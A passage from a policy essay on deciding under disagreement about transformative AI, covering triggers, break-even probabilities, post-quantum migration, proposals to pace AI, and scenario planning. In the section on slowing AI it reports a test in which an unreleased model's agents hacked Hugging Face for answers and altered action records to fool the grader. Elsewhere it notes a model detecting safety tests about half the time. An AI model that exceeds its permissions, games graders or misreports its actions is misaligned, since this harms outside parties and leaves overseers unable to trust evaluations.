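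A conditional promise between companies would be more credible. If each would prefer that all of them paused but fears being the only one to do so, each could promise to pause if the others did, with outside inspectors to confirm it. The AGI clause was badly defined, but Microsoft could have gone to court over it. Anthropic's pledge was clearer, but nobody had a contract that let them object when the company withdrew it.

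### Judging a trigger

A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off an agreed action. How useful it is depends partly on how long the action takes. Suppose a company needs eight months to secure its models against theft, and the relevant ability doubles every four months. The ability will quadruple before the work is finished, so the trigger has to fire at a quarter of the dangerous level. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in about seven months, so a company that started an eight-month programme when its models reached High would not have finished before they reached Critical.

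The people who write a trigger should also ask whether different testers would get the same result. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was so uncertain that nobody could have said whether Sol had passed a trigger set at 100 hours. Results also depend on the harness, the software around the model. A trigger set at 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have fired for Astra with one harness but not with the other. 虎嗅网 gives an example from a safety document. In August OpenAI found that it had tested GPT-Live with a different back-end configuration from the one it released, and some results changed significantly when it repeated the tests. A well-written trigger therefore specifies the tools, memory and permissions the system has during the test, and requires a new test when they change.

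How certain people need to be before they act depends on the action's downsides. If safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. So it makes sense for a company to add safeguards as soon as it cannot rule out a dangerous ability. A partner would reasonably demand much stronger evidence before its rights were ended, because ending them wrongly could do as much damage as failing to end them when justified.

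Smaller steps would also give the parties less reason to fight over each finding. Microsoft and OpenAI could have divided economically valuable work into ten fields and cut the revenue share by two percentage points each time independent testers found that OpenAI's systems outperformed people in one of them. On revenue of $20 billion, each finding would have been worth $400 million a year, instead of $4 billion for a single finding covering all work, and a mistake about one field would not have affected the other nine. The contract could also have set a final date in case the testers never agreed, as the October 2025 terms did for research methods.

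All of these triggers depend on what AI systems can do or on how developers build and sell them. 虎嗅网 suggests another threshold, the point at which people can no longer do without AI. A firm that uses a fairly reliable system will keep staff who can take over when it fails. As failures become rare, the firm has less reason to pay these staff, and any who remain get out of practice. No laboratory would announce that a bank or hospital had passed this point, but the organisation could test this by switching the system off for a day and measuring how much of its normal work the staff could still do.

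## Planning while experts disagree

Governments, firms and schools can't wait until everyone agrees on whether transformative AI exists. A finance ministry has to write next year's budget, and a head teacher has to decide what pupils will study in January.

Planners can err by acting as if transformative AI has arrived when it has not, as when a firm dismisses staff whom its AI cannot replace. They can also respond too late, as when a government has no help ready for people who have lost their jobs to AI. False alarms can do harm. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, per 100,000 people vaccinated.

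### When preparation is worth its cost

Suppose that preparation costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20 if transformative AI has arrived. If the probability of arrival is *p*, the average loss from doing nothing is 20*p*, which exceeds the cost of preparing once *p* is above 1/20, or 5%. At 10%, the average loss is 2, twice the cost of preparing, so a planner should prepare despite being 90% sure that preparation will prove unnecessary.

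People who disagree about *p* can still agree about what to do. If a sceptic puts *p* at 3% and a believer puts it at 60%, both should support a step that is worth taking whenever *p* is above 2%, and reject one that is worth taking only when *p* is above 70%. A committee could therefore work out the break-even probability for each proposal and debate only the proposals whose break-even probability falls between its members' estimates.

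Planners also need the probability of the event that would make the step useful, and that event is rarely the existence of AGI. A hospital that wants to protect itself from automated hacking needs to know how likely such an attack is. A narrow system could carry one out, so the share of researchers who say that AGI exists is of little use to the hospital.

The break-even probability depends on three quantities. Let *F* be the cost of preparing if transformative AI has not arrived, *C* the total cost if it has arrived and the planner has prepared, and *L* the loss if it has arrived and the planner has not prepared. Preparing has the lower expected cost when *p*, the probability that transformative AI has arrived, is greater than *F* / (*F* + *L* − *C*).

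| Situation | *F* | *C* | *L* | Prepare if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The basic example | 1 | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| The planner can recover half the spending after a false alarm | 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 2.6% |
| Preparation prevents only half the loss | 1 | 11 | 20 | 10% |
| A false alarm does extra damage | 5 | 1 | 20 | 21% |
| A false alarm does almost as much damage as doing nothing | 19 | 1 | 20 | 50% |

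How easily a step can be reversed matters a great deal. A firm needs less evidence to rent extra computers for three months than to sell its factory.

A planner who needs five years to prepare also has to consider the probability that transformative AI will be here five years from now. Suppose there is a 3% chance that it is here today and, if it isn't, a 4% chance that it will arrive in each following year. The chance that it will be here within five years is then about 21%. Preparation that takes five years should start now, although a weekend's work could wait until next year.

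Waiting can still be sensible if better evidence is coming. Suppose there is a 10% probability that transformative AI has arrived, and a free test will settle the question in six months. If it has arrived, there is a one-in-ten chance that the harm will strike before the result. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.1 × (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1), or 0.29 units, much less than the 1 unit lost by preparing immediately. If the chance of early harm is one in two, the expected loss from waiting rises to 1.05 units, and it is slightly better to prepare at once.

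This argument for waiting assumes that the test will give a clear answer, which it may not. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra could tell around half the time that it was being safety-tested, and that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe. Economic data would be harder for a model to distort, but they could take years to show a transformation.

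### The call for faster post-quantum cryptography

US security agencies faced a decision of this kind in December 2026. Much of the internet relies on public-key encryption, such as RSA, which a large enough quantum computer could break, though nobody has built one yet. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology chose replacements designed to resist quantum attacks. They include ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures that show a message or software update is genuine.

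On 30 November Anthropic published four mathematical papers that it credited to an internal Claude model. One described a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind both standards. Eurasia Review's *When AI Accelerates Mathematics, Can Global Digital Trust Keep Up?* explains that the attack gains its advantage only as a parameter called the ring degree grows, and both standards fix that parameter at 256. A group of outside cryptographers found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

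Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that recent advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question, but still called on industry and government to upgrade quickly. A separate NSA advisory tells operators of national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they use and to deal with equipment they can't update (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). From 1 January 2027, new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

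Delaying the move to these standards would leave organisations with weaker protection for longer, even though the standards have just lost some credibility. Anthropic said that it was now somewhat less confident in their mathematics over the long run. But ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports outside cryptographers' point that a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires.

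Long lead times strengthen the case for acting early. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Suppose a department finishes replacing its encryption in 2031 and needs its messages to stay secret for ten years. An adversary that gets a quantum computer able to break the old encryption in 2038 could read messages from 2029 and 2030 while they still need to be secret. Equipment bought now can also cause problems, because some of the hardware that checks software updates is difficult or impossible to change later. The NSA warned that the wrong purchases could force owners to replace hardware at great expense, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

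The danger from quantum computers was enough to justify this work before Claude found anything. An executive order earlier in 2026 had moved federal agencies' deadline from 2035 to 2030. The agencies' joint statement also described AI as bringing "the most significant and rapid technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution." This is close to claiming that transformative AI is arriving, but the advice would be the same if the claim were false.

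The episode also led to a false alarm. Rumours spread that AI researchers had broken RSA itself, and Musk repeated them. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne criticised Anthropic for letting speculation build for weeks. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly to new algorithms. However, Vadim Lyubashevsky, a cryptographer at IBM, warned that premature changes could do more harm than good.

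Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should have an initial plan by 2028, finish their highest-priority work by 2031 and complete the change by 2035. The NCSC recommended a "measured approach" for most users. Britain and the United States could both be right, because a breach of a military system holding secrets would do more harm than a breach at a small shop. But on 26 November the Bank of England warned that incompatible national plans could disrupt international financial services.

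Organisations can limit the harm from being wrong by making their cryptographic algorithms easy to replace, which specialists call crypto-agility. They don't have to guess which algorithm will fail. An earlier Claude model had already found a way to compromise HAWK, another candidate for post-quantum use, and US officials dropped HAWK. Eurasia Review recommends pretending to withdraw an algorithm and timing how long it takes to restore normal service.

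### Steps that do and don't depend on the verdict

The case for replacing old encryption is clearer than the case for most decisions about AI, but planners can sort AI decisions in the same way.

| Who decides | Sensible under either verdict | Sensible only if transformative AI is here or very near |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and labour ministries | Track hiring by age and occupation; be ready to pay benefits quickly | Move most taxation from wages to capital |
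| Central banks | Test banks against an AI boom and an AI crash | Set interest rates for growth above 10% |
| Security agencies | Replace old encryption; fix weak hospital systems | Take emergency control of data centres |
| Firms | Sign short software contracts; keep staff who can check AI's work | Close whole departments |
| Schools | Supervise important exams; teach pupils to check AI's answers | Stop teaching skills that AI has |
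| AI developers | Protect models from theft; report incidents | Stop training stronger models |

Governments have a fiscal reason to watch wages. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year, and most of that came from work. If a government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%, a fall in the workers' share of output from 53% to 43% reduces revenue from 22.95% of output to 21.45%. But if AI also makes the economy 7% larger, the government collects as much as before. The budget is most at risk if AI replaces workers without adding much growth. With transformative growth, the government would have plenty to tax, and the distribution of the remaining income would be the harder problem.

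A government can improve unemployment support without first deciding which of those futures to expect. The United States already extends benefits automatically in states where unemployment passes certain levels. It could add a similar rule for occupations that lose jobs unusually fast, and would pay nothing extra if none did. Automatic rules are especially useful if legislatures are slow to act, and only 5% of the experts in CFR's survey expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI.

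Central banks have made both errors with earlier changes in productivity. In the 1970s the Federal Reserve overestimated how much the US economy could produce and kept interest rates too low, according to research by the economist Athanasios Orphanides. In 1996 its chairman, Alan Greenspan, suspected that computers were raising productivity faster than the statistics showed, so he resisted calls to raise rates, and inflation stayed low. He was right, but the same guess about another technology could have been wrong.

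A central bank can change its interest rate at the next meeting, so it can respond to inflation and employment without deciding whether AGI exists. It can't undo a banking crisis so easily, so it has reason to ask now what would happen to banks if AI companies stopped paying for data centres, or if real interest rates rose by five percentage points because investors expected a boom.

Some firms have already acted too early. In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. By May 2025 its chief executive had admitted that focusing on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna was hiring people again. It could recover because customer-service agents are fairly quick to train. A law firm that takes on no graduates for five years can't later hire people who have spent those five years learning its clients' business. It would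 need much more confidence in AI to stop recruiting graduates than to recruit slightly fewer.

Schools have the longest lead times. A child who started school at five in 2026 will turn 18 in 2039. The LEAP panel's forecasts imply roughly a 20% chance that most of its members will agree by then that AGI exists. Schools shouldn't ignore that chance, but it isn't high enough to justify leaving a child unable to write or do mathematics, because the child can't get those school years back.

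Schools can experiment more freely with anything they can change within a term. New York City's schools banned ChatGPT in January 2023 and reversed the ban that May, so their caution did little harm. Estonia planned to give 20,000 older pupils access to AI tools from September 2025. If these pupils learn less, Estonia can withdraw the tools before younger children use them.

### Whether to slow AI down

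Slowing AI development is much more divisive. People disagree about how likely disaster is, but also about what an unnecessary delay would cost.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress. He worried that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by OpenAI's July test of an unreleased model's ability to exploit software flaws. The model's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find answers. They then altered records of their actions to fool the automated grader, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and do hundreds of billions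 of dollars of damage.

His plan starts with independent evaluators who work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He does not want to halt training. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He believes that even an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

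The value of a delay depends on how much of the possible loss it would prevent, which nobody has been able to test. Suppose a delay gives up 1 unit of benefit to reduce a possible loss of 20 units. If it prevents a quarter of the loss, it is worthwhile only if the loss is more than 20% likely, but if it prevents nearly all of the loss, that threshold falls to just over 5%.

Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and slower progress overall. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a newly trained model could help build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research. It also delayed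 the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

A waiting period is one of the better ideas for a time of disagreement, because it would slow development little if AI is not improving itself quickly. If people still take six months to develop each generation, waiting 90 days before using a new model to help build the next might delay them only slightly. But if each generation could help produce the next in a week, the wait would limit AI to about four generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow about five, and Anthropic's 14-day wait about 17. The rule would still need to define a new model, or a developer could make hundreds of small updates and claim that none counted.

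Critics object to the proposals on several grounds. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would create a cartel, since large companies can afford to comply and new ones can't. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That much money could make any evaluator reluctant to upset its client. A public fee on all AI developers could pay for inspections without letting each company choose and pay its own inspector.

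Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had spoken at length about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off. Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. These are good reasons to limit regulators' powers and to keep Anthropic from writing the rules. But they don't help us judge whether the danger is real, because a company can benefit from a necessary rule.

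Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) suggests a compromise in which companies could keep developing AI as fast as they like, but would have to test each model thoroughly before release, as drug companies test new medicines. This would protect customers and interfere less with research. But the model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so a rule about release would not have stopped it. Unlike a drug, an AI agent with an internet connection can act on the outside world during a test.

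Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the proposals may be too weak. He supports audits but doubts they will have any enforcement power, and he notes that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still oppose one that included every relevant country and company.

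That answer would help show how much of Amodei's objection is about competition. He reportedly estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay by all the American companies would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The extra year or two he hopes to gain would use up all of it, unless China also slowed down or restrictions on AI chip exports held it back. Observer mentions Chinese concern that the calls for restraint are an attempt to stop the country catching up. That concern makes an agreement harder to reach.

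Competition also discourages American companies from slowing down alone, as Anthropic's weakened promise to pause shows. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

President Trump has refused to slow AI down, and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" it, according to the Associated Press. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said that day, adding that there would probably be no second place (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). If he is right, an unnecessary delay could be almost as bad as the disaster it was meant to prevent. In that case, which is the last row of the table of break-even probabilities, a planner should act only if the probability of disaster is above 50%. Trump and Amodei could therefore agree about the probability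 of disaster and still disagree about whether to delay.

On the same day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator would also check the controls, and an independent board committee would oversee the process and make sure the company fixed any problems.

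These precautions are easy to take and make sense whether or not transformative AI has arrived. But the accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or single method of testing, so two companies with the same fault could get different reports. The signatories accepted that laws might eventually make sense, but for now a board that receives a bad report can decide for itself what to do.

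### Three strategies for uncertainty

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, a 2023 article for the International Monetary Fund, the economist Anton Korinek proposed a more general way to plan without knowing how fast AI will advance. He recommended that policymakers test their plans against three scenarios. In the first, AI raises productivity but people keep finding new work. In the second, AGI arrives within 20 years, and in the third, it arrives within five. The third scenario would mean AGI by 2028, one of the years Hassabis now suggests.

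The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has long used a related method called robust decision making. Analysts run each policy through many possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. One simple way to compare the results is by regret, which is a policy's loss in a given future minus the loss from the best policy for that future. The losses in this table are invented.

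| Policy | Ordinary progress | AGI in 20 years | AGI in 5 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 6 | 20 | 18 |
| Build the capacity to respond | 1 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Overhaul taxes and benefits now | 10 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Building capacity is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but it is never very bad, so a government could choose it without agreeing on the probability of each future. However, the people who estimate the losses can still decide the result, so the disagreement could shift from probabilities to losses. If building capacity had a loss of 15 in the fastest future instead of 8, its largest regret would be 13, and the overhaul would look better.

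Scenarios also leave out whatever their writers failed to imagine. In a 2025 RAND paper on AGI and national security, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd listed five problems: decisive new weapons, shifts in power between countries, amateurs who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act for themselves, and instability. They warned that progress on one could make another worse. A ministry that studied each problem separately would miss, for instance, that a crash programme to build a decisive weapon first might frighten a rival into attacking.

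Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in resilience, which means making society better able to limit harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that probability estimates of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. They prefer policies that help defenders find software flaws, require companies to report incidents, and fund research that reduces the uncertainty. They are wary of keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because that could concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those few failed.

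Many resilience measures also help against ordinary accidents. A hospital that can work for a day without its computers is safer whether the cause is an AI agent, a human criminal or a flood. Recovery is possible, though, only if enough survives the initial damage. Software companies can repair a flaw after an attack, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it has spread. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for society to adapt. If it spreads faster, resilience will fail in the most serious cases.

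In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse start from the opposite expectation, arguing that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade. To illustrate the difficulty, they imagine past events happening ten times as fast. The 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours, and leaders would still have needed to sleep. The dangers they discuss include new weapons, dictatorships that no longer need human soldiers, and disputes over the rights of digital minds.

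They accept that people could leave some of these problems to more capable AI later. Others need attention before the explosion, because the chance to act may disappear. For example, countries might agree to share the gains from AI while none of them knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

The best objection is that preparing for such a long list of dangers could take a great deal of money and political attention. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an intelligence explosion, and ten dangers that would each have a 10% chance of appearing if it happened. Each danger then has only a 3% chance overall, so a separate preparation that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20 would save only 0.6 on average. A general measure that costs 1 and halves the harm from all ten would save 3. This favours helping institutions make good decisions quickly, as they advise, over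 writing detailed rules for each danger. Rules written early could also be bad and hard to remove.

Supporters of all three strategies could back faster incident reports, better-trained officials and the replacement of old encryption. They would find it harder to agree on who should have access to powerful models. OpenAI limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Someone who expects very rapid progress may think this gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same abilities. Someone who relies on resilience may worry about the thousands of hospitals and small firms outside the group, which have to defend themselves without the best tool for finding their weaknesses.
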